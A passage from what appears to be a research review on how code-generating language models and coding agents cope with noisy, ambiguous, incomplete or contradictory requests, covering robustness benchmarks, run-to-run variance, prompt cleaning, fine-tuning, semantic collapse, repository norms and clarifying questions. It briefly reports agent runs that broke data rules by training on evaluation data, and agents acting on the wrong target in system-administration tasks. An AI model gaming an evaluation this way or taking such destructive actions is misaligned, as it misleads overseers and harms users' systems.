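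An agent also has sources other than the request. If a developer writes "emtpy input", the error trace and the code still contain the correctly spelled `parse(body)`, and Kim and colleagues kept all such pieces unchanged. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) comes closest to testing whether intact pieces compensate for damaged text. Ismailov and Asanova deleted the descriptions of 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode about a tenth at a time, in up to ten steps. When the function kept its descriptive name, 85% of the programs still passed the original tests. With a neutral name, the median pass rate was 65%. One intact name can therefore compensate for a lot of damaged text. However, the problems are public, so the model may have used the name mainly to recall a known solution, and an agent working in a company's private code can't rely on that.

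It may also help that an agent can run its code and notice a mistake, whereas a model in a single-function test gets one attempt. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving a model the same misspelled request with and without a command line.

### Small changes that matter

High robustness is not always good. A model that recognised a famous exercise from its first line and recited the solution would have a perfect Robust Drop of zero, because it would hardly use the rest of the prompt. It would also miss any change that called for different code, such as the one-character change from 400 to 404 in the request "should return a 400 and keep running".

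Ismailov and Asanova tested this with the same 50 problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tasks by replacing one word at a time, for example "maximum" with "minimum". Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote solutions, which Ismailov and Asanova ran against the tests for the original task. About 46% of the programs passed, so those programs probably solved the familiar problem instead of the new one. When a technical term replaced an everyday word, 56% passed. For a problem about counting runs of "non-space characters", every model kept splitting the text at spaces even when the description said "phonemes", the sounds of speech.

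Some of the 54% of programs that failed the old tests probably failed the new task too, since models had also failed to solve between 8% and 15% of the unaltered problems. Some programs that passed the old tests may also be correct for the new task, because some altered tasks may have the same answers as the originals on the test inputs. Many prompts also contradicted themselves, because the description changed but the function kept its old name. With a neutral name, the median pass rate on the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at noticing a replaced word.

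These errors make the exact rate uncertain but do not remove the objection. A useful robustness test would pair each harmless change with a change of similar size that alters the task, and grade the altered task with new tests.

### Why identical input gives different code

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is, since each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T).

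Suppose a model fixing the server crash has two likely continuations after the check for an empty body: `return` with a probability of 60% and `raise` with 40%, at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at T = 0.1 about 98% and 2%. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step. A program that continues with `raise` needs code elsewhere to catch the error, so the two versions soon have little in common. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes differences ranging from a renamed variable to a completely different algorithm.

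Output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to rounding, parallel computation, differences in hardware, and the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With seven digits of precision, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which other users' requests are in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores, and everything written afterwards can then differ.

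Some models don't let users choose a temperature. GPT-5 is one of them, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Coding agents add more variation, because the commands they run may take a different amount of time or print slightly different output each time.

### How much repeated runs differ

According to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), the first systematic study of such variation, by Ouyang and colleagues, found that the correctness of ChatGPT's code changed between repeated requests. This variation still affects comparisons of current models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications, ran the full test three times for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Differences of about 0.01 in the overall grade, such as the one between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, were too small to rank the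 models.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected the most extensive data, running three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses, two temperatures and ten repetitions, for a total of 60,000 runs. Across the ten repetitions of the same setup, the highest and lowest resolution rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread. Repeated runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. An improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may therefore be due to chance, as may a loss of that size after a change in wording.

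Bjarnason and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of m attempts succeed, it equals C(c, k) / C(m, k), averaged over the tasks. Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, resolved 63.5% of the issues in a single attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded for 76.2% of the issues, and all five succeeded for 49.1%. If every issue had the same 63.5% chance of success, all five attempts would succeed for only about 10% of them. Instead, most issues had the same outcome in all five attempts, and the randomness was concentrated in the remaining 27%.

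A benchmark score can look steady while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same setup with the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A developer working on a single task will notice this inconsistency.

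Variation between identical runs can distort worst-case measures of noise. A Robust Pass computed from those five identical runs would be 47%, even though the input contained no noise. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the most probable token. For a model on a company's servers, the comparison should include several runs of the unchanged prompt.

Variation between runs can also be harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0. The programs differed in names, comments and the order of the code, but all were correct. Variation is mostly of this kind on tasks well within a model's ability, while on tasks near its limit some runs succeed and others fail.

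### Reproducing a result

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a team's situation more directly by repeating a single job many times. An agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could edit the code to improve the predictions. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The starting code scored 0.7148. Each of six combinations of agent and open model did the job 52 times with identical settings.

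Leaving out ten runs that broke the rules on data, the averages of the six combinations lay within 0.0095 of each other. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was typically 0.0107. When they compared two combinations by the averages of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The number of runs that each option needs is roughly

n = 16 × sd² / gap²

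where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For two agents on the same small model, with sd = 0.0104 and gap = 0.0039, n is about 113. Few teams will run a job that often, so a trial with a handful of attempts won't settle which of two similar assistants is better.

Repetition is more useful for getting one good result. The best of three valid attempts had a median score of 0.7493, compared with 0.7412 for one attempt, and most of the benefit came from avoiding unusually bad runs. The ten runs that broke the rules included the seven highest scores, partly because some had trained on data reserved for evaluation. A team that keeps the top score will therefore tend to keep a run that broke the rules, unless it checks for violations first, as it should. The method also needs a way to score attempts,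 which for an ordinary bug fix means good tests. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement.

A team that must reproduce a result should save the generated code, not just the prompt. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a finished program again, its score changed by about 0.0002, while two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average. Recording the agent's version and the model's name does not guarantee the same result, since the company that hosts a model can change what runs under that name. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes two ways to get identical output from the model itself. A team can run an open model on its own machines and control the sources of randomness, or it can store the model's responses and reuse them when the same steps occur again. Stored responses do not help with new requests.

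### Cleaning the request first

One remedy for noise is to have a language model fix the wording of a request, with instructions to keep its meaning, before passing it to the code model. Yang and colleagues tested three versions of this with three open models on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of LeetCode problems. One gave the cleaning model a few examples of noisy and clean text, another used a much larger model as the cleaner, and the third had the code model clean its own prompt repeatedly until the text stopped changing.

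Repeated self-cleaning was the most stable cleaning method, but its effect on Pass@1 ranged from −6.6 to +4.3 points and averaged almost zero over all 27 combinations of model, benchmark and noise. The large cleaner added 4.3 points for one model on HumanEval prompts with typing errors, but lowered scores on paraphrased prompts by 12.6 points on average. In one case, cleaning with examples cut a score from 80.0% to 19.2%. Paraphrased prompts have no spelling to correct, and rewriting them again can lose details. Cleaning also adds at least one model call to every request.

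Spelling errors in ordinary words are the safest to correct automatically. Correcting identifiers is riskier, because changing `parse_data` to `parse_date` would turn a valid request into a misleading one.

### Training on noisy requests

Models can also be trained to cope with noise. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, took about 30,000 pairs of a coding instruction and its answer. They added typing errors, synonyms or rephrased sentences to the instructions and left the answers unchanged. They then continued training small open models on these pairs, aiming for a misspelled instruction to lead to the same program as a correct one. Varying the kind, share and amount of noise produced 198 trained models. The table shows the average Pass@1 on HumanEval for the main comparison, in percent.

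| Prompts in the test | Before further training | After training on clean pairs | After training on noisy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Noisy | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the relative loss from noise, which fell from 12.8% after clean training to 8.2% after noisy training. But nearly all of the improvement in absolute scores came from the additional training itself. Adding noise to the training pairs raised scores on noisy prompts by half a point and lowered scores on clean prompts by one point. On these averages, noisy training would raise the overall score only if more than about two thirds of requests were this noisy. Results varied by model, and DeepSeek-Coder scored lower after noisy training than after clean training, even on noisy prompts. A mix with 50% to 70% noisy pairs gave the best balance.

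This approach needs a correct answer for every noisy request. Yang and colleagues developed a method, NTRL-Code, that works without answers or tests and uses cleaning only during training:

1. The model cleans the noisy request. If the length changes by more than half, the software discards the cleaned text and keeps the original.
2. The model writes 64 programs from the resulting text.
3. The software converts each program into a tree of its grammatical structure, replaces the names of variables and functions with placeholders, and groups programs with identical trees. One program from the largest group becomes the target.
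4. The model writes 32 programs from the original noisy request.
5. Each of these earns a reward. Half of it depends on similarity to the target, a quarter on containing a block of code, and a quarter on not repeating the prompt.
6. The software adjusts the model so that programs with high rewards become more likely.

After 100 rounds, Pass@1 on noisy prompts rose by 3.0 to 4.0 points on average, depending on the model. This recovered only part of the loss. Typing errors had lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's Pass@1 on HumanEval by 11.6 points, and it regained 1.8. The smallest model gained 4.0 points on noisy prompts but also 3.2 on clean ones, so most of its gain was general improvement rather than resistance to noise.

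The target program can also be wrong, because the method never runs it. For the smallest model and prompts with typing errors, the target passed the tests in 54.3% of the tasks, compared with 44.9% for a program picked at random, so agreement between samples is only a weak sign of correctness. In the same setting, the length check rejected about three quarters of the cleaned prompts. The training ran on eight high-end graphics chips and requires access to the model's internal parameters, so users of closed models such as GPT-5-Codex can't use it. It also did little for requests with faulty content. On 57 prompts with missing, contradictory, ambiguous or multiple requirements, acceptable answers rose from six to eight.

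## Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requirements

Better spelling cannot repair a request whose content is faulty. A perfectly typed request can still omit a fact, use a phrase with two meanings, or ask for two things that exclude each other. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, measured what each of these defects does to generated code. Their definitions come from the literature on software requirements:

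- An incomplete description does not define what the program should do for every possible kind of input in every possible situation.
- An ambiguous description has more than one interpretation, for example because its wording is vague.
- A contradictory description contains statements that conflict with each other.

"Server crashes on empty input, fix it" is incomplete. "Handle empty input gracefully" is ambiguous, because returning an error and importing zero records could both count as graceful. "Return a 400 and report the import as successful" is contradictory. Incomplete and ambiguous requests are underspecified, because several programs could satisfy each one. No program satisfies a contradictory request taken literally, so whoever writes the code has to ignore part of it.

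### Damaged descriptions of small tasks

One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a triangular prism, which is half the triangle's base times its height, times the length of the prism. For a base of 10, a height of 8 and a length of 6, the answer is 240. A model wrote a correct function from the original description. Larbi and colleagues then tested three altered versions. Without the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input, which didn't fit the task. An ambiguous version described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the function returned only the area of the triangle, which is 40 in this example. A contradictory version mixed requests for a computed result and a written formula, and the function returned both, although the task requires a single value.

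For the full experiment, GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers checked the new descriptions, rated 85% as something a developer might plausibly write, and found the intended defect in 93%. Larbi and colleagues corrected the rest by hand. They then had seven models write code from all the versions and graded it with the original tests. The models were GPT-4 and one small and one large model from each of the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows Pass@1 in percent, averaged over the seven models.

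| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 42.1 |
| Incomplete | 45.5 | 24.3 |
| Ambiguous | 40.4 | 25.6 |
| Contradictory | 6.6 | 17.0 |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points, but losses for individual models ranged from 11.6 points for the small CodeLlama on ambiguous MBPP tasks to 77.5 points for the large Qwen2.5 on contradictory HumanEval tasks. Larger models did somewhat better than small ones on HumanEval, but this advantage mostly disappeared on MBPP.

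Most of the wrong programs ran without crashing, so a developer would have seen no error message. On the original HumanEval descriptions, 24% of GPT-4's programs ran but failed a test. The share rose to 54% for incomplete descriptions, 65% for ambiguous ones and 89% for contradictory ones.

When programs did crash, Larbi and colleagues sorted the errors by type. They associate incomplete descriptions with syntax and type errors, ambiguous ones with attribute and key errors (the code asks for a property or an entry that does not exist), and contradictory ones with name and value errors. Only the first association has much support. Type errors, which occur for example when a test passes three numbers to a function that accepts two, made up 2,573 of the 3,114 errors. Incomplete descriptions produced 37% of the type errors and the original descriptions 22%. The link between ambiguity and key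 errors is based on 18 errors in total. Name and value errors were more common with the original descriptions than with the contradictory ones.

### Asking a model whether a description is clear

A programmer who notices an unclear description can ask about it. To test whether models notice, Larbi and colleagues had each one label 300 original and 300 damaged descriptions as clear or unclear. Scores on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses, ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. When the models had to name the defect in a damaged description, GPT-4 reached 0.55 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP. Most models were best at recognising contradictions and worst at recognising ambiguity.

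Larbi and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, go ahead without reacting to poor requirements. But no people did the labelling task for comparison, and many of the "clear" descriptions may not have been clear. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 44% of benchmark descriptions contain ambiguity worth fixing. A model that correctly flagged such a description would have been marked wrong. The models tested are also several generations old.

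### Semantic collapse

A second way to detect unclear requests, without relying on a model's opinion, is to have the model write several programs and compare what they do. If the description has two readings, some programs should follow one and some the other, and the software can turn the difference into a question for the developer. ClarifyGPT (2024) uses this method. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested the assumption that the programs will differ in this way.

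A description d has a set I(d) = {P₁, P₂, ...} of all programs that are valid readings of it. The program the developer wants, P*, is one of them. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. For the list 3, 7.5, "apple", the description allows a program to return 3 (the largest integer), 7.5 (the largest number) or "apple" (the last text in alphabetical order).

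Richter and Papadakis group the programs by behaviour rather than by their text. Two programs P and P′ belong to the same group if P(x) = P′(x) for every x in a set of test inputs T. The choice of T matters. On the list 3, 9, "apple", the largest integer and the largest number are both 9, so a set without decimal numbers would put these two readings in one group. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a program, which starts the first group.
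2. The model writes another program from the same description, and the software runs both on all inputs in T.
3. If any output differs, a second group exists and the procedure stops. The model has shown that it sees more than one reading.
4. If the outputs match, the model writes another program, up to a limit of k. If all k programs fall into one group, the model has collapsed onto one reading.

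This semantic collapse is benign if the single reading is P* and detrimental otherwise, and telling which has happened requires knowing P*. On the mixed list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number each time, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer.

Richter and Papadakis ran the procedure with k = 10 and a temperature of 0.8 on three models and three benchmarks: 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems published after the models' training data ended. Larbi and colleagues made the underspecified MBPP tasks, and the other two underspecified sets come from Akli and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of underspecified tasks for which all ten programs behaved identically.

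| Underspecified tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8 | 50.3 | 73.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.6 | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Programs did vary more when descriptions were damaged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average disagreement between two programs nearly tripled. But in most rows of the table, more than half of the tasks gave no sign that anything was missing. (The differences between GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 deserve some caution, because the published pass rates of these two models on incomplete tasks are identical at every sample size, which looks like a copying error.)

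With the original descriptions, the models agreed on a wrong program in about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Making the descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory raised the rate on MBPP to between 23% and 55%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate on MBPP rose from 11.1% to 23.0% with ambiguous descriptions, 32.3% with incomplete ones and 49.7% with contradictory ones. Its rate on HumanEval rose from 3.0% to 11.0%.

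On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are hard, the rate barely changed, from 32.4% to 31.9%. The models agreed on wrong answers about as often when the description was complete, so detrimental collapse can mean that a model makes the same mistake every time even though it has not misread the task.

### Dialogues in which nobody asked

Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 mini to test how collapse affects question-asking. The model writes up to ten programs. If they fall into more than one group, it asks about the difference. A second language model, which knows P*, answers the question, and the process repeats with the extended description. If all programs agree, the user receives one of them and the conversation ends. The table gives pass rates in percent. Its last column shows the share of tasks for which all programs in the first round agreed on a wrong answer, so the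 user received it without being asked a question.

| Tasks | No questions | With questions | Original description | Wrong, nothing asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

Asking clarifying questions recovered nearly all of the loss on HumanEval. On MBPP, it recovered between a third and almost half of the loss for ambiguous and incomplete tasks, and hardly any for contradictory ones.

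The questions the model did ask were not always useful, because they could concern only differences between programs it had already written. If all ten programs return the largest number from the mixed list but two crash on an empty list, the model asks about empty lists. After one round of questions, the share of MBPP tasks with a wrong consensus had risen to between 37% and 77%. Pass rates rose as well, so this does not mean that the questions did harm. A conversation ends only when all programs agree, so every task that remains unsolved eventually ends in a wrong consensus.

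### How much ten matching answers prove

Suppose that the next program would behave differently from the others with probability ε. Then k programs in a row all agree with probability (1 − ε)^k. To rule out a given ε with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most δ = 0.05, which gives

k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

rounded up to a whole number. For ten programs the equation can be solved for ε:

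```
k = 10:   0.05 = (1 - e)^10    so  e = 1 - 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26
k = 25:   0.05 = (1 - e)^25    so  e = 1 - 0.05^(1/25) = 0.11
e = 0.01: k = log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 programs
```

Even after ten identical answers, the chance that the next one differs could therefore be as high as about 26%. Reducing this limit to 1% takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks at $1.30 for one program per task, $13.04 for ten and $391 for 300.

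Generating more programs reveals some of the hidden readings. With 25 programs instead of ten, GPT-4.1 mini's rate of detrimental collapse fell from 11.1% to 8.5% on the original MBPP tasks and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also lowered the rate on MBPP, from 15.1% to 10.3%, without requiring more programs.

The formula only gives an upper bound on how often the model would write a program that behaves differently, not on how often the developer meant something else. If the model never interprets the request as asking for the largest integer, all 300 programs will return the largest number, and their agreement won't help the user discover the other meaning.

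### When the description rules out the right answer

A failed test shows that the model's program differs from the one the benchmark's creators intended. This counts against the model only if it could have inferred the intended program from the description. Richter and Papadakis assume that it could, because their definition includes the intended program, P*, among the valid readings of the description.

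Some of the damaged descriptions break this assumption. One HumanEval task asks for a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. The "contradictory" version asks for lowercase letters to become capitals and existing capitals to stay as they are, which is a clear request for a different program, not a contradiction. A model that follows it turns "Hello" into "HELLO", while the original example gives "hELLO". The original description of one MBPP task asks for the elements that two lists share. The altered one adds that the result should include only elements not in both, an instruction the intended program violates.

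The average Pass@1 of 6.6% on contradictory HumanEval tasks is poor evidence that the models lack programming skill. A careful programmer would ask which of the conflicting statements to follow, but a benchmark that only runs the code gives no credit for asking.

It is harder to assign blame when a description is ambiguous or incomplete. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool that writes extra tests for patches that have already passed a benchmark, uses a rule for this. A patch that violates a stated requirement is wrong. If the requirement is unstated but at least half of the other models met it, a reader could evidently infer it, so a patch that misses it is also wrong. If more than half missed it, the description is at fault. In one task, a program had to write results to a file whose name followed a colon in an option, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution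 also handled file names that contain a colon. The description did not make this clear and many patches did not support it, so *TestJack* treats it as a defect of the task.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that semantic collapse, in which most models share the same misreading, weakens the rule. The rule then excuses all of them, even if a person would have understood the description. Models may also detect an unstated requirement but leave it unimplemented, because they are often instructed by the software around them to change as little as possible.

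The rule would probably attribute the error on the mixed list to the description, and rightly so. The model's guess was reasonable, since many people would also take 7.5 as the maximum of a list containing 3 and 7.5. But the developer still got the wrong program and no warning. The results of Larbi and colleagues therefore understate the models' skill, though they give a fairer picture of what happens when somebody sends a faulty description and accepts the first answer.

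### Descriptions that contain the same fact twice

The damage was much smaller when descriptions included examples. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 35.7 points on ambiguous MBPP tasks but only 5.0 on underspecified HumanEval tasks and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench. Unlike most MBPP descriptions, those in the other two benchmarks give sample inputs and outputs, which Akli and colleagues generally left in place when they removed a requirement. One HumanEval task asks the model to insert a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. The altered version says only to insert it into the list, but the example, in which inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, still shows where the number goes.

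The samples of incomplete and ambiguous HumanEval descriptions that Larbi and colleagues print no longer include their examples. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 lost 29 and 39 points on such descriptions, although newer models and lighter changes to the text also play a part.

Akli and colleagues tested how repetition in a problem statement affects the way models handle flawed requirements. They ran ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on all of HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. LiveCodeBench problems often give the same fact in more than one place, because each has a full text, limits on the input values, a description of the input and output format, and several worked samples. Removing one requirement from the description lowered Pass@1 by 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Replacing precise words and function names with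 vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

Averages over ten models exaggerate how much LiveCodeBench's richer descriptions protect against a missing requirement. The eight open models solved only 7% to 32% of its problems to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. GPT-5 mini solved 52.5% and lost 4.0 points when a requirement was missing, or about 8% of the problems it had solved, compared with 10% on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 3% of the problems it had solved on LiveCodeBench and 10% on HumanEval, so the richer descriptions did protect it.

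On LiveCodeBench, removing a requirement also turned many wrong answers into right ones. Across all ten models, 294 answers improved and 387 got worse. One problem gives the lengths of roads between cities and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. Given the full description, a model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 on the sample instead of 11. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line that limits road lengths to 10⁹, the model used the right formula. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had led the model to a shortcut that works only for special road maps. They examined 54 such improvements by Claude Sonnet 4 and attribute 39% to deleting a line that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and 35% to deleting one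 that had suggested a wrong algorithm.

These explanations are plausible for single cases, but chance could produce most of the improvements. The study also added formatting noise, such as missing colons, which leaves the task unchanged. Its totals imply that this noise turned 296 wrong answers into right ones and 338 right ones into wrong ones. Removing a requirement corrected no more answers than this noise did.

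Akli and colleagues found 27 problems on which at least two models did better after the researchers removed a requirement. Chance alone would produce about 31 such problems if each model's improvements fell on random problems. When the researchers made the wording vaguer, there were 69 such problems, against about 58 expected by chance. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the case for leaving requirements out on purpose is much weaker than the case for adding a sample input and output. Like a statement of the desired behaviour, a sample takes a line or two and can make up for a gap elsewhere in the request.

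### Requirements outside the request

In an existing project, a correct patch must also meet requirements that the request does not mention. These are project conventions or things the developer takes for granted, often including security. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to write down such implicit requirements and measure how often agents miss them.

They first interviewed ten experienced engineers at large companies about what they need to know before they start coding. They sorted the answers into six categories of necessary information: the intended function and its limits, the business meaning, the technical context, interfaces and protocols, code structure and naming, and the exact meaning of data structures. They then collected 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. GPT-5.4 compared each issue with the project's accepted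 patch and listed the information missing from the issue as questions and answers. After a model and two of the researchers checked these lists further, each task had an average of 4.5 missing points.

One task comes from OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool. The issue reports that importing tab-separated files removes spaces at the edges of values even when the user has switched this off. It does not mention that comma-separated imports must stay the same, so an agent that changes the code shared by both formats would fix the reported problem but could break comma-separated imports.

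Zhou and colleagues combined three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models and ran every combination twice on each task. The combinations resolved 31.5% of tasks on average, and the best, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. For each failure, GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of the run and identified the earliest stage (requirements, planning or code) at which the agent went wrong. Its answer matched that of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

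Agents failed at the requirements stage in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. This was the most common cause of failure for most combinations. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex failed at this stage in 26.4% of its runs, which accounted for 44% of its failures. Claude Code with the same model failed at this stage in 40.5% of its runs, which accounted for 67% of its failures, although the two agents resolved almost the same number of tasks.

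The figures probably overstate the role of requirements. The judge assigns each failure to the earliest error, so when an agent misses a requirement and later writes faulty code, the failure counts only under requirements. In addition, the lists come from patches the projects accepted, and some points may be choices one developer made that nobody else could have guessed. Yao and colleagues tried to solve this same problem with their rule.

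Zhou and colleagues also measured how many of the listed points appear in an agent's record, but this is a weak indicator of success. OpenCode's records covered the smallest share of the reference plans, yet it had the highest average resolution rate. An agent may take a point into account without writing it down.

Some requirements missing from a request are written down elsewhere in the project. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates. Jinja's contributor guide requires a changelog entry with every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja function, wrote tests and updated the documentation. Its patch passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

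Other requirements appear only in the existing code. In Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, if malformed characters make the existing function fail, it repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks but left out this repair, and its patch still passed all 18 checks.

He and colleagues tested three smaller models on 121 tasks from six Python projects and checked the patches against the projects' norms as well as the functional tests. Without extra guidance, between 31% and 60% of the patches passed the functional tests, but only 0.8% to 3.3% also followed every norm that applied. Requiring every norm is strict, because more than eight applied to the average task. On average, the models followed 58% to 66% of the applicable norms.

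Many projects now list their conventions in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read before they start. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found that their median length is 818 words, 98% contain at least one rule, and three quarters have rules on code conventions. He and colleagues built RepoNorm, a tool that automatically extracts norms from a project's documents and code. With its output, the models followed 33% to 49% of the norms on tests, documentation, changelogs and style, compared with 25% to 34% without it. The share of tasks on which they passed the functional tests also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, though this gain was not statistically significant. At most 8.3% of the patches passed the tests and followed every norm. A reviewer can spot a missing changelog entry in seconds, but the missing repair in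 Tiktoken might go unnoticed until a user's text contains a malformed character.

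## Asking the developer or guessing

A coding assistant that receives the request "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" can ask whether the server should return an error or report an import of zero records. It can also choose to return an error and write the patch, with or without mentioning in its final message that this was an assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, sorts responses to incomplete queries into the same three groups: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having recognised a gap.

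### When a question is worth the interruption

The best response depends on the chance p that a guess is wrong and on what each outcome costs the developer. In the following example, all the minutes are invented. A wrong silent guess costs 60 minutes, because the developer notices it only after building on it. A stated assumption takes one minute to read and, if wrong, 15 minutes to correct. A question costs six minutes, which the developer spends returning to the task, reading and answering. The expected costs are then:

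```
guess silently       60 x p
state and proceed    1 + 15 x p
ask                  6
```

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess silently | State and proceed | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 min | 1.2 min | 6 min |
| 10% | 6 min | 2.5 min | 6 min |
| 30% | 18 min | 5.5 min | 6 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 8.5 min | 6 min |

Asking is better than guessing silently when p, the chance that the guess is wrong, exceeds 10%. It is better than guessing and stating the assumption only when p exceeds (6 − 1) / 15, or 33%. If the rest of the server already answers bad requests with status 400, p is small and a one-line note stating the assumption is enough. If nothing in the code favours one of the three possible patches, p could be as high as two thirds, and the agent should ask.

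The table assumes that the question uncovers the missing fact. If it does so only with probability h and the agent otherwise guesses silently, asking takes an expected 6 + (1 − h) × 60 × p minutes. With p = 50% and h = 30%, that is 27 minutes, barely less than the 30 minutes for guessing.

Some wrong guesses do far more harm than an hour of lost work, for example when an agent deletes the wrong database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of system-administration tasks based on real incidents. The instructions varied in how clearly they named the goal and the target, and in how far damage could spread. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions didn't name the target clearly, while the possible extent of the damage had only a weak effect. It should have a strong effect, because the calculation above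 multiplies p by the size of the damage.

An agent also has to estimate p, and its own confidence is an unreliable estimate. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. After a semantic collapse, for example, a method that compares a model's programs finds no differences to ask the developer about.

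### Questions about small tasks

In an early test, *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand into 762 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete ones. Vague wording alone often left no need for questions, because the examples and function names still gave the answer, so they added a wrong alternative, such as "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". Five models, including GPT-3.5, could respond with code or questions, and more than 60% of the responses were code.

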